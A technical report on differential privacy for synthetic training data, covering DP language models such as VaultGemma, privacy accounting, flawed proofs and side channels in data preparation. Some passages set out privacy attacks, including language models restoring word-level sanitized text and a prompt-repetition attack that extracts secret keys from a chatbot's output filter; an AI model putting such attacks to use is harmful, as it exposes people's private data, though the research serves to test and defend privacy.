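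The text itself can also be damaged in ways that a downstream task score doesn't measure. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examines the length, grammar and vocabulary of text from DP-tuned models, as well as the accuracy of classifiers trained on it.

### Large models trained with DP from the start

*VaultGemma* measures how much quality a whole language model loses when it is protected during training. The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers compare the model with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without DP, and with GPT-2, a much older one. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) adds a test of factual accuracy, the share of statements in a model's text that are correct.

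| Test (scores in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. DP may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the data and much of the recipe of Gemma 2, which is a generation older than Gemma 3. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which tests specific facts that may appear in only a few documents.

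Training on this scale depends on very large batches. In each step, the noise in every coordinate of the summed gradient has a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping length C. Over a billion coordinates, this gives a noise vector about 19,000C long, while no single sequence can contribute more than C. VaultGemma averages over about 518,000 sequences per step, which reduces the noise to roughly 0.04C. With 1,000 sequences, the noise would be about 19C, far larger than the averaged gradient, which can be at most C long. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. Few organisations could afford that for every model they need.

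### One budget for any number of models

The main argument for a DP dataset is that it can be reused. Under basic composition, training ten models on the raw data, each with DP at ε = 1, uses up a total privacy budget of ε = 10, while training any number of models on one dataset made with DP at ε = 1 uses up only ε = 1.

Careful accounting narrows the difference. If each of the ten runs satisfies zero-concentrated DP with ρ ≈ 0.0175, which gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the total ρ is 0.175 and the total ε is about 3.3. To keep the total ε at 1, the agency would need √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much noise in every run. Tuning runs that use the raw data also count toward the total, and an agency that plans one model may train dozens.

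In the 50-question survey, the DP dataset had to protect 1,225 counts, while a model needed ten. If every model needs ten counts and the agency answers each model's request separately, the noise per count reaches 171 people after about 120 models, matching the noise in the counts used to build the dataset. Direct releases are more accurate below that rough break-even point and the dataset is more accurate above it, although fitting rows to the noisy counts adds some error.

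A DP dataset also saves work because the owner runs only one DP computation. Every later model can then be trained with ordinary software and no DP overhead, including models that are too large to train with DP.

Developers can also read a DP dataset to find bugs, filter out bad examples, or pay someone to label it. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues point out that developers can't do any of this when they train directly on private records. Synthetic rows don't correspond to real respondents, though, so developers may see that a column has impossible ages but not whose form is wrong.

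### Accuracy is not inherited

A model inherits the dataset's privacy guarantee but has no similar guarantee of accuracy, because no later computation can restore information that the noise destroyed. Errors in the dataset affect both the model and the contractor's estimate of how good the model is.

Suppose the contractor sets aside some of the noised survey rows as a test set. If a model predicts a person's true answer with probability a, it matches the noised answer with probability 3a/4 + (1 − a)/4 = 1/4 + a/2. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores only 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. A contractor who knows how the coin works can use the formula to recover the 90% from the 70%. A contractor who tests on the training rows may instead overestimate the model's accuracy, because a network that has memorised every noised answer scores 100% on those rows but gives the true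 answer for only 75% of those people.

The noise also makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose 28% of people in the north and 32% in the south used drugs, and the agency surveyed 5,000 in each region. With true answers, the four-point difference is 4.4 times its standard error, which is strong evidence. In the noised data, the expected shares are 39% and 41%, so the difference is halved and is 2.0 times its standard error. A real effect could easily fail a conventional significance test.

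Synthetic data can make analysts overconfident because a generator can produce as many rows as they like. Suppose 30% of the population would answer "yes" to both of two questions, and the agency measures the count among its 10,000 respondents with noise that has a standard deviation of 171 people, or 1.7 percentage points. If it then generates a million rows, software that treats them as a million real people reports a standard error of 0.046 points. The actual standard error, from noise and sampling combined, is about 1.8 points, nearly 40 times as large. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain the true share only about 4% of the time.

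To correct for this, analysts need to know the mechanism and the size of its noise. The agency can publish both without weakening the guarantee. AIM also supplies error bounds for its marginals, including those it didn't measure. Testing a model on the raw records is the most direct check, but it uses those records again and so needs its own privacy budget.

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues note that data good enough for general trends can still give wrong answers in particular hypothesis tests. They cite a 2024 interview study in which researchers and data scientists saw promise in wider access to data but worried that DP noise would lead to incorrect conclusions. The study recommended checking DP synthetic data against real uses and setting clear standards for when to use it. A good score on a general quality measure therefore doesn't justify a new use of the same dataset.

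### A rule of choice

The choice depends first on the threat, because the noise has to be added before the earliest point an outsider can reach. This can rule out options that need less noise. If respondents don't trust the collector, or the collector expects someone to steal its records, the noise has to be added during collection, and the collector should ask few questions of many people. If outsiders will see only the training data, a trusted agency can make a DP dataset centrally with far less noise. DP training is enough if the raw data can stay secure, and adding noise to the predictions is enough if the model can also stay secure.

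Where more than one option remains, the choice depends on the number of uses. For one or two models with a known purpose, direct DP training is the natural starting point, especially for text and other complex data. For many models, or for purposes not yet known, a DP dataset is better because the privacy loss doesn't grow with further use. For tables with a dozen or so columns, a DP dataset is worth trying even for a single model, since the AIM results came so close to those on real data.

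The size of the dataset determines whether the chosen option will work. In the experiments above, a few thousand rows were enough for a simple model of a small table at ε = 1, with a loss of one or two points of accuracy. With the 303 records of the Heart dataset, the loss at the same ε was eight points. Fine-tuning a language model takes tens of thousands of records or more, and 69,504 GPS routes were too few for a usable generator even at ε = 10. An owner with only a few hundred records may do better to publish a few noisy statistics instead of a dataset or a model.

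## Checking what the dataset's guarantee covers

This report has so far assumed that each DP dataset's guarantee is known. In practice, a contractor gets a file and a description of it, and the description may be wrong. A model inherits only the guarantee that the dataset actually has. If the producer miscalculated ε, the ε claimed for the model is wrong too. If the noise protects single words, the model's guarantee also covers only single words, not the people who wrote them.

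### Synthetic data without a DP mechanism

The contractor should start by asking which step added random noise, and what ε, δ and privacy unit the producer claims for it. The contractor can't learn this from labels such as "synthetic", "anonymised" or "distilled". Several popular methods make artificial training data without DP, though their developers often suggest that the final model must be private because it was never trained on a real record.

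Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested four such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos of ten kinds of object. They gave 500 photos wrong labels and trained 32 models with each method, including each of the 500 in the private data for 16 models. A model can usually learn a wrong label only by memorising it, so these photos stand in for the most exposed people in a dataset. An attacker with access only to the final model then tried to tell which of the 500 had been in its private data. The table gives the share of those photos the attacker correctly identified while wrongly picking only 0.1% of the absent ones. Blind guessing would identify 0.1%.

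| Method | What the final model trains on | Test accuracy | Photos found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | All the real photos | 94.78% | 100% |
| Coreset selection | 20,000 of the real photos | 92.57% | 72.94% |
| Data-free distillation | Generated images, with answers from a model trained on the real photos | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| Diffusion | New versions of the real photos, made by an image generator | 82.64% | 12.65% |
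| Dataset distillation | 10,000 artificial images, optimised from outside photos | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | All the real photos | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | All the real photos | 90.36% | 9.31% |

Coreset selection keeps the photos that a model tends to forget during training. It kept about 74% of the mislabelled photos, so the attack found nearly all the ones that it could have found.

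In data-free distillation, a "teacher" model trained without differential privacy learns from the private photos, a generator makes images that suit the teacher, and a "student" model learns the teacher's answers to those images. The student never sees a private photo, but private information still leaks because the teacher's answers carry some of what the teacher memorised. In one case, a generated image looked nothing like the private photo, yet the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. PATE also trains a student on teachers' answers, but it adds noise to the teachers' votes, and that noise provides its privacy guarantee.

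Dataset distillation did well on this test when it started from outside photos. When it started from the private photos, the attack on the trained model still found only 1.51% of the mislabelled ones. But the artificial images looked almost the same as the originals, so anyone who opened the dataset could recognise the photos. A weak attack result on a model therefore doesn't show that its training data is safe to share.

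Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the four methods offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. Distillation that started from outside photos leaked slightly less than the noisier version of DP-SGD, but it was three points less accurate and took about 100 times as long. It also has no ε to limit how much more leakage a better attack could find.

Synthetic tables have the same problem. Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* describes the 2025 MIDST challenge, whose participants submitted more than 700 attacks on synthetic tables made by diffusion models. The best attack with access to the generator identified 46% of its training records at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The best attack using only the synthetic rows, which are all a contractor would have, identified 25%.

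Leaks of genetic data are permanent because people can't change their genomes. *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026) describes a test of artificial genomes on the cohort of CanPath, Canada's largest population health study. The genomes came from HAPNEST, which assembles them from segments of real ones, and recombining segments doesn't by itself give a DP guarantee. *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models* proposes publishing synthetic records and withholding the generator, but acknowledges that this gives no measured protection of the kind DP provides. Anything those records copied from real people can still reach a contractor's model trained on them. In *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*, attacks on language models that produce synthetic genetic variants succeeded less often when the models were trained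 with DP.

### The dispute over "privacy for free"

Dong, Zhao and Lyu's *Privacy for Free* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICML, reported that condensing a dataset to a small number of artificial images, also called dataset distillation, greatly improves privacy. An attack did 1.06% better than guessing against models trained on condensed data, compared with 92.8% better against models trained on a random 1% of the real photos.

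*No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) showed that the two figures came from different tests. For condensed data, the attacker had to judge every photo in a pool, half of which were in the private dataset. For the random 1%, the attacker had to judge only the photos that the model had trained on and an equal number of others. The second test is much easier for the attacker, because a model reveals little about photos it never used. When Carlini and colleagues ran the first test on both, the random 1% scored 1.6% and the condensed data scored 1.06%. That difference is within the margin of error, so the test did not show that condensing protects privacy better than discarding 99% of the photos at random.

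They then built a pair of neighbouring datasets to make the leak as visible as possible. One contained a single photo from one of the ten classes, and the other contained two photos from that class. After condensation and training, an attacker could tell which dataset a model came from 100% of the time. If condensation had been DP with ε = 1, no attacker could have been right more than about 73% of the time.

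The original paper also gave an "empirical ε" of 2.3, calculated from the attack's hit rate and false-alarm rate. An attack can establish a lower bound on ε, if the experimenter allows for chance, but not an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues add that averages hide the worst cases. An attack with only 1.22 hits per false alarm across a whole dataset could still expose an identifiable tenth of the people in it with no false alarms.

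The paper also contained a mathematical proof of privacy, which assumed that training picks each possible model with a probability that falls exponentially with the model's total loss. This is the exponential mechanism, a well-known DP mechanism, so the proof assumed the kind of randomness it needed to establish. Ordinary training doesn't pick models this way. The condensed data also gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, 59%, while earlier researchers had reached 64% and 66% with DP-SGD at ε = 2.

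### An error in a proof

Some datasets come from a mechanism that adds calibrated noise, but the calculation behind the noise is wrong. ADePT, which researchers at Amazon Alexa published in 2021, rewrites a user's utterance to hide the original. It encodes the utterance as a vector of n numbers, scales the vector down if its length exceeds C, and adds Laplace noise to each number. A decoder then turns the result back into text. By post-processing, a model trained on the rewritten text would inherit the noisy vector's guarantee.

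Laplace noise has to match the list's sensitivity, which is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in its n numbers. The developers put this at 2C because two lists of length at most C are never more than 2C apart, but that is the straight-line distance. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) gives a counterexample with n = 2. The lists (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) both have length about 0.94C, so the software doesn't shrink them. Each number changes by 4C/3, for a total of 8C/3. With noise scaled for 2C, the probabilities of some outputs differ by a factor of e^(4ε/3), more than the e^ε that the developers claimed.

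Habernal proves that the true sensitivity is 2C√n, where n is the length of the list. The developers didn't publish n, but typical encoders use between 32 and 1,024 numbers, so the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the stated one. The mechanism does satisfy DP, but with ε multiplied by √n. If n is 32, a claimed ε of 1 becomes 5.7, and an attacker who starts out 50% sure can become 99.7% sure instead of 73%. If n is 1,024, ε becomes 32.

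Habernal also simulated encoder outputs to see how often the error matters for ordinary inputs. When each list had 32 numbers, almost every pair of lists was further apart than 2C, so almost none of the simulated utterances had the protection claimed for ε.

The developers could fix this by limiting the sum of absolute values instead of the length, or by keeping the limit on length and adding √n times as much noise. Habernal expects either change to reduce accuracy, so the published accuracy results don't apply to a version that satisfies the stated ε.

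A reader can catch this kind of mistake without following the proof by checking that the clipping suits the noise. Laplace noise needs a limit on the sum of absolute changes, and Gaussian noise needs a limit on the straight-line distance. DP-SGD clips by straight-line length and adds Gaussian noise, so its two steps match.

### Records and people

A correct proof protects one privacy unit at a time. If the unit is a record and someone contributed k records, that person's guarantee comes from applying the definition k times. Let D₀ be the full dataset, and remove the person's records one by one to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

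Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

and after k steps

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ.

This result is called group privacy. The total ε grows in proportion to k, and the total δ grows exponentially. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues used k·e^(kε)·δ, a simpler and looser bound on the total δ, to convert (2, 10⁻²⁴) per record into (40, 4.7 × 10⁻⁶) for a user with 20 records. Summing the series exactly gives a δ of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 130 times smaller. The ε is still 40, which by itself guarantees almost no privacy.

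Zero-concentrated DP avoids the rapid growth in δ. Its parameter ρ becomes k²ρ for k records. A record-level ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.068. For 20 records, ρ rises to about 27, which converts to ε ≈ 66 at the same δ. The general formula gives no guarantee at this δ, but an ε of 66 is little better for the user.

The producer can avoid the conversion by making the person the unit from the start, which means keeping at most a fixed number of records per person and scaling the noise to that number. With Laplace noise on a count, a limit of 20 records needs 20 times the noise of a limit of one. A limit of three needs only three times the noise but discards much of what the heaviest users wrote. If the health agency surveys the same people every year, all of a person's forms have to count as one unit.

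User accounts only approximate people. Someone may have two accounts, and a forwarded email may sit in ten mailboxes. Removing one of those mailboxes leaves nine copies of the message in the dataset, and a user-level guarantee doesn't hide the content they share.

### Noise on single words

Some developers make a text private by replacing individual words at random. Suppose a company does this with randomised response and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It keeps each word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9,999) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others. To keep even half of the words, it needs an ε of about 9.2, and at ε = 10 it keeps 69%.

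A customer's message that says "my doctor switched me from metformin to insulin last week" might appear in the dataset as "my doctor lantern me from metformin to insulin orchard violin". A reader can still tell that the writer probably has diabetes, and a language model could fill in "switched" from the context.

None of this breaks the guarantee, which compares texts that differ in one word, such as "aspirin" in place of "metformin" with the other nine unchanged. An attacker who can read "insulin" nearby already expects a diabetes drug at that position, and the ε of 10 limits only how much the noised word there can add. If all ten words change, group privacy gives ε = 100.

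Many published methods are more likely to replace a word with one of similar meaning. They use a variant of DP with a looser limit for words that are further apart in meaning. The resulting text reads better and keeps more of the original meaning.

*Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well language models can undo word-level noise. One attack gives a model some pairs of original and noised text and prompts it to restore other noised text. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, the recovery rate ranged from 72% for LLaMA-2 to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this recovery may come from memorization, because the attack connects noised text with passages from the language models' own training data. The post-processing theorem assumes no other access to the raw data, so it does not cover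 a model that was trained on the originals. The rates therefore may not carry over to private messages that were not in any language model's training data.

Context can still reveal a lot when a method randomises each word separately. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) calls the clues that remain "contextual vulnerability". It reports that language models rewriting the noised text could infer the original meaning and sometimes weakened the protection measured in tests. The rewriting could also improve both the quality and the privacy of the text, and the paper recommends that data owners do it themselves before release. The theorem allows this without increasing ε, provided the rewriting model works only from the noised text. But the proven guarantee still covers only single words, both for the rewritten text and for any model trained on it.

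### Relatives and housemates

Even a person-level guarantee protects only one person at a time, and people's data is often correlated. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) argues that DP can therefore fail to hide what an individual wants hidden. In the paper's example, Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. An attacker asks how many people at Bob's address are ill. One person changes the count by 1, so with ε = 0.5 the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 2. An answer of 12 is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely when the true count is 10 as when it is 0, so an attacker who started at 50% is now 99.3% sure that Bob is ill.

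The usual reply is that Bob's own record contributed very little to the attacker's conclusion. Had he refused to take part, the true count would have been 9 or 0, and the same answer would have been e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as likely if the count were 9. The attacker would have been 98.9% sure. DP limits the difference between the attacker's conclusions with and without Bob's record, and the Bayesian theorem from 2008 proves that limit for attackers with any outside knowledge, including knowledge of how a disease spreads.

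Kifer and Machanavajjhala wanted to limit what the attacker learns about Bob, whichever records it comes from. They proved that no mechanism can do this for every possible kind of correlation and still release useful statistics, so any such limit requires stated assumptions about the data. In their later framework, Pufferfish, the data owner specifies the secrets to protect and the kinds of correlation to allow for. Post-processing preserves Pufferfish guarantees, so a model trained on the released data can inherit them, but they don't always compose when the owner releases something else from the same original data.

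A data owner who expects strong correlations within small groups can also make the household the unit of privacy. For Bob's address, the sensitivity becomes 10, the noise scale rises tenfold to 20, and the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to at most 62%. The extra noise seems worthwhile when someone collects data on whole families at once, as a school or a census does, because no family member decides alone whether to take part. In a genetic dataset, where parents and children share half their DNA, a guarantee for one genome leaves each person partly exposed through relatives.

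### Learning about someone from everyone else

DP doesn't hide correlations across a whole population, which are what a model is trained to learn. Suppose the drug survey covers 2,000 night-shift workers and 1,200 of them, including Bob, answered "yes". An attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob uses drugs learns that he works nights, queries a model trained on the data and raises the estimate to about 60%. Without Bob's answer, the figure would have been 1,199 out of 1,999, or 59.98%, so nearly all of what the attacker learned came from other people's answers.

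If the survey had covered only two night-shift workers, the share answering "yes" would have been 50% with Bob's "yes" and 0% without it. A DP mechanism adds enough noise to blur that difference, so a model trained on its output can't depend much on Bob's answer.

Someone who accuses a model of leaking personal details should therefore run the same attack on similar people who weren't in the raw data. If the model guesses their answers as well as it guesses the participants' answers, it has learned a pattern. If it does better on the participants, some of the information came from their own records, and DP limits that information.

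The pattern can still harm people, including those who refused the survey, and a smaller ε would do little to prevent this when thousands of answers show the same pattern. Preventing this harm requires limiting what the agency publishes and what others may do with it. A data owner who promises respondents that nobody will be able to infer their answers is promising more than DP can guarantee at any ε that leaves the data useful.

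### What a large ε still rules out

At ε = 10, an attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 99.995%, and how close a real attacker can get depends on the mechanism. Under randomised response, an attacker can reach that limit, because each respondent's report is true with 99.995% probability, which makes the dataset nearly identical to the raw answers.

Suppose instead that the producer built the dataset from counts with Gaussian noise and reports ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁶, using Bun and Steinke's conversion, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 1.35. The f-DP curve for Gaussian noise shows that the best possible test for telling two neighbouring datasets apart is right 79% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its hit rate is 7.4%, while the pair (10, 10⁻⁶) alone would allow 99.995%. These rates are averages over the noise. With a probability of about 2.4%, the noise leaves the attacker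 at least 99% sure of the correct dataset.

The producer should therefore pass on ρ or the whole curve along with ε, because nobody can recover either one from ε and δ without knowing the mechanism.

*Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published in June 2026 by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, gives a similar comparison. Researchers at Lausanne University Hospital found a setting with Gaussian noise in which the standard conversion from ε puts the risk at 99%, while f-DP analysis proves that no attacker can exceed 26%. This matters to hospitals because the guidelines they follow, such as those of the European Medicines Agency, refer to the risk of re-identification or inference, not to ε. The researchers add that in experiments even an ε of 100 often limits practical attacks well. Those experiments cover only the attacks people have tried, whereas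 the 26% bound holds for every attack.

A large ε also protects secrets that are hard to guess, under any mechanism. Suppose one customer's message contains a random 12-digit account number. Without that message, an attacker would guess the number with probability 10⁻¹². If the privacy unit is a message and ε is 10, a model trained on the dataset can raise this probability to at most e^10 × 10⁻¹² + δ, which is about 2 in 100 million plus δ. For a random four-digit PIN, the same bound is more than 1, so it guarantees no protection. The bound for the account number also exceeds 1 if the customer repeated it in three messages, because ε for the three together is 30, and e^30 is about 10¹³.

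## Checking that no later step goes back to the raw data

A model trained on a dataset can have no privacy guarantee even if the dataset's ε is correct. The mechanism's proof covers only the table the mechanism received, and the post-processing theorem covers only later computation that doesn't use the raw data. In most projects, staff also read the raw records to prepare that table before the mechanism runs, and to test or tidy the results afterwards. A guarantee for the model has to account for each of these uses.

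### Value ranges and category lists

Generators such as AIM and MST need a fixed list of possible values for every column, so software first sorts numbers such as ages into bins. It usually takes the lowest and highest values from the raw table. Suppose one respondent in the drug survey is 97, everyone else is between 18 and 80, and the software splits the ages from 18 to 97 into 20 equal bins. To write the synthetic rows, it picks a random age within each row's bin, so some rows may show people in their nineties. Without the 97-year-old, the bins would stop at 80 and no synthetic row could show such an age. No finite ε allows an outcome that is possible with one person's record and impossible without it. The same problem arises if the list of occupations comes from the answers and only one respondent is a lighthouse keeper.

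Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, measured this leak on a public table of wines. They chose a wine with a value of 289 in one column, where no other wine exceeded 146.5, and 440 in another, where no other wine exceeded 366.5. They then trained generators with and without that wine, using ε = 1 for the binning and ε = 1 for the generator. When the software had read the column ranges from the raw data, an attack based on simple statistics of the synthetic columns, such as the minimum and maximum, told the two cases apart almost perfectly. When the ranges came from an outside source or a DP procedure, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one setting.

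*Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the attack still failed with ε = 100 for both steps. It also failed when the target was unusual but lay inside the range of the other wines. So the attack mainly exploited the ranges, though other attacks may find weaknesses in the generators.

The DP procedure counts the values in bins that double in width, such as 32–64 and 64–128, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the range covered by bins whose noisy count is high enough. The 97-year-old shares a bin with everyone over 64, so the range probably ends at 128 with or without that record. Using this procedure reduced the quality of the synthetic data by about 2.5% for three binning methods and 8% for a fourth. Ganev and colleagues recommend a trusted public codebook where one exists, because it uses no privacy budget. For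 ages, the agency could fix a range of 0–120 before it collects any forms.

Many public packages read the ranges from the raw data, so the ε they report leaves out this step. AIM's developers wrote in their paper that they "cheat" in this way.

A language model's vocabulary, the set of words and fragments into which it splits its input, is the text equivalent of a category list. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary by querying it about 820 million times, and found the usernames of individual Reddit users in it. That text was public, but a vocabulary built from medical notes could expose a patient's rare surname in the same way, even if the model was trained with DP-SGD.

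### Deduplication

Developers delete duplicate records because models memorise repeated text more easily, and because a person whose data appears many times has a weaker privacy guarantee. But whether the software deletes a record depends on the other records in the table.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this dependence to attack image classifiers. Their software scored the similarity of two photos and treated a score of 0.9 or more as a duplicate. To find out whether a target photo was in the dataset, they added altered copies of it that each scored about 0.9 against the target but only 0.81 against one another. If the target is absent, the software finds no duplicates and keeps every copy. If it is present, the software keeps one photo from the group and deletes the rest. The attacker then only has to check whether the model learned the copies.

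In the main experiment, they added 256 such copies to CIFAR-10, deduplicated the photos and trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some with the target photo in the original dataset and some without it. When the DP-SGD analysis gave ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the attack showed that the real values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The proof for DP-SGD is correct, but it applies to the deduplicated photos, and deduplication here turns two original datasets that differ in one photo into two that differ in 256.

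Even so, Debenedetti and colleagues advise developers to keep deduplicating, because duplicates cause worse leaks in practice. If the privacy unit is a person, the software can avoid the side effect by comparing each person's records only with one another, so that removing a person never changes anyone else's rows. The software can also delete anything that matches a fixed public collection. Deduplicating the DP dataset itself doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, although it doesn't undo the effect of repeated records on the mechanism.

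Choosing a subset of the raw records to train on creates the same dependence. *CoLA* (2026) distinguishes attacks that identify the chosen records from attacks that identify everyone in the original pool, including people whose records the software discarded.

### Bounding the cost of preparation

In some preparation steps, one person's data slightly affects many records. Suppose 500 of 10,000 respondents leave out their income, and the software fills each gap with the average of the other 9,500. Changing one of those 9,500 incomes changes all 500 filled-in values. The group privacy bound then multiplies ε by 501, the number of changed records, although each filled-in value changes very little.

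Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, get a much better bound by measuring how far the records move. They define smooth DP, which limits how much a mechanism's output can change when any number of records change, as long as the total distance moved is small. Their proof goes from one prepared dataset to its neighbour in two steps. The first changes one person's record, which the ordinary DP guarantee covers, and the second moves all the other records slightly, which smooth DP covers.

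If each record is a list of numbers with length at most 1, one person can move the average by at most 2/9,500, and the 500 filled-in values by a total of at most about 0.105. If a Laplace mechanism scales its noise to a sensitivity of 1, and its statistic changes no faster than the records do, the overall guarantee is 1.105ε.

Deduplication weakens the privacy guarantee much more because deleting a record counts as moving it by a distance of 1. If no record has more than about five near-copies, counting itself, one person can affect up to ten records, and the same formula gives 11ε. If the software instead replaces each group of near-copies with its average, and near-copies are at most 0.01 apart, the formula gives 1.1ε.

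These bounds rely on assumptions about the data, such as at most 500 missing incomes. The agency can't simply check such an assumption, because the check also uses the raw data. The assumption can also fail badly, as in Hu and colleagues' worst case, where no two records are close enough to count as duplicates but all of them are close to one extra point. Adding that point makes the software delete every other record.

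Propose-test-release is a method for dealing with this problem. The owner proposes a limit, computes how many records would have to change before the data exceeded it, and adds Laplace noise to that number. If the result is below a threshold, which is about 14.5 records when the test uses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the owner releases nothing. The test adds its own ε to the total. Hu and colleagues work this out for principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few.

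### Settings, repeated runs and training code

Producers rarely run a generator only once. They try several settings, compare the results with the raw data and keep the best. The chosen setting can reveal information about that data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows this with a classifier that separates two groups of points. Adding eight outliers to the 40 training points changed which value of one setting gave the highest accuracy, so anyone who learned that value could infer whether the outliers were in the training data.

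Keeping only the best of several DP runs uses more of the privacy budget than a single run. Suppose a respondent answers the drug question by randomised response, but the agency repeats the coin tosses five times and keeps a "yes" if any of the five reports is "yes". The result is "no" only if all five reports are "no", which has probability (3/4)⁵ for someone who didn't use drugs and (1/4)⁵ for someone who did. The ratio is 3⁵ = 243, so ε is 5 ln 3, the same as if the agency had published all five reports.

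Papernot and Steinke show that choosing the number of runs at random avoids most of this privacy loss. If each run is pure ε-DP and the number of runs follows the logarithmic distribution, publishing the best run is 2ε-DP, however many runs there are on average. In the coin example, an average of about 21 runs gives a ratio of 4.8, because a "no" often means there was only one run and so reveals little. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives an example in which the general bound for this kind of selection is nearly exact, so a tighter bound would need further assumptions.

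When the generator is a neural network, its training code can also mix people's records. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn that batch normalisation does this by rescaling each example using averages over the whole batch. One record then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that record's influence. They also warn that most software shuffles the records into fixed batches, while the usual accounting assumes that it draws each record independently, so the real ε can be up to four times the reported one.

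### Choosing a model on raw validation data

Suppose the contractor trains two models, A and B, on the DP dataset, and the agency tests both on the true answers of 1,000 respondents it kept out of that dataset. The agency publishes the model that gets more answers right, or A if they tie. Each model gets 700 right, so the agency publishes A. Now add Bob to the test. B predicts his answer correctly and A does not, so B wins 701 to 700 and the agency publishes B instead.

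The probability that the agency publishes B is 0 without Bob and 1 with him. The definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ would have to be at least 1, which gives no protection. An attacker who has both models and knows the other 1,000 answers learns for certain that Bob took part.

Respondents whose records are only in the training data keep their guarantee, because for them choosing the winner is post-processing. This holds as long as the split into training and validation records doesn't depend on their data, which the agency can ensure by assigning each person at random and independently. People with records in both groups have no guarantee, because a single unprotected use of their data removes it.

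The agency can protect the validation records by adding noise to the comparison. One added person changes B's lead by at most 1, so Laplace noise with scale 2 gives ε = 0.5. The agency publishes B if the noisy lead is above zero. Without Bob, A and B are tied, so it publishes each half the time. With him, B leads by 1, and the agency publishes B 70% of the time and A 30%. The probability of publishing A is therefore 0.5/0.303 ≈ 1.65 times as high without Bob as with him, which is e^0.5, the most that ε = 0.5 allows. If B were 20 answers ahead, the agency would choose A only about once in 44,000 tries.

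For a longer list of candidates, *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) adds Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε) to each model's validation accuracy, where n is the number of validation records. Each noisy score is ε-DP for those records, and the agency has to account for the number of models it scores. It can avoid this privacy loss by testing on a public survey or on part of the DP dataset, though noise in the DP test answers makes the results less precise.

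### Filters and corrections

To try to prevent copying, some producers delete every synthetic row that matches a raw record. If the generator would normally write about 50 rows with a certain combination of age, region and occupation, and the finished table has none, somebody with that combination was almost certainly in the raw data. The missing rows reveal this because the filter checks for exact matches in the raw data without adding noise.

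Other producers test the whole table, releasing it only if the synthetic rows are not too close to the raw ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, found that all twelve synthetic-data companies they reviewed used such tests or filters, and that five of them did not offer DP. The tests add no noise, so an attacker who can run them on chosen tables can work out exact facts about single records. With access to one fitted generator and its test scores, the researchers reconstructed 78% to 100% of the most unusual records in five datasets. Training the generator with DP did not stop the attack, because the leak came from the scores.

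Filters on a finished model's answers have the same weakness. Some chatbots and coding assistants block any output that matches their training data. Debenedetti and colleagues built such a filter for an open language model and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list, though the model had not been trained on those keys. Their attack repeats a guessed piece of text several times in the prompt, so that any capable model would repeat it again. If the system doesn't, the guess is probably on the list. The researchers recovered about 90% of the keys by extending correct guesses one fragment at a time.

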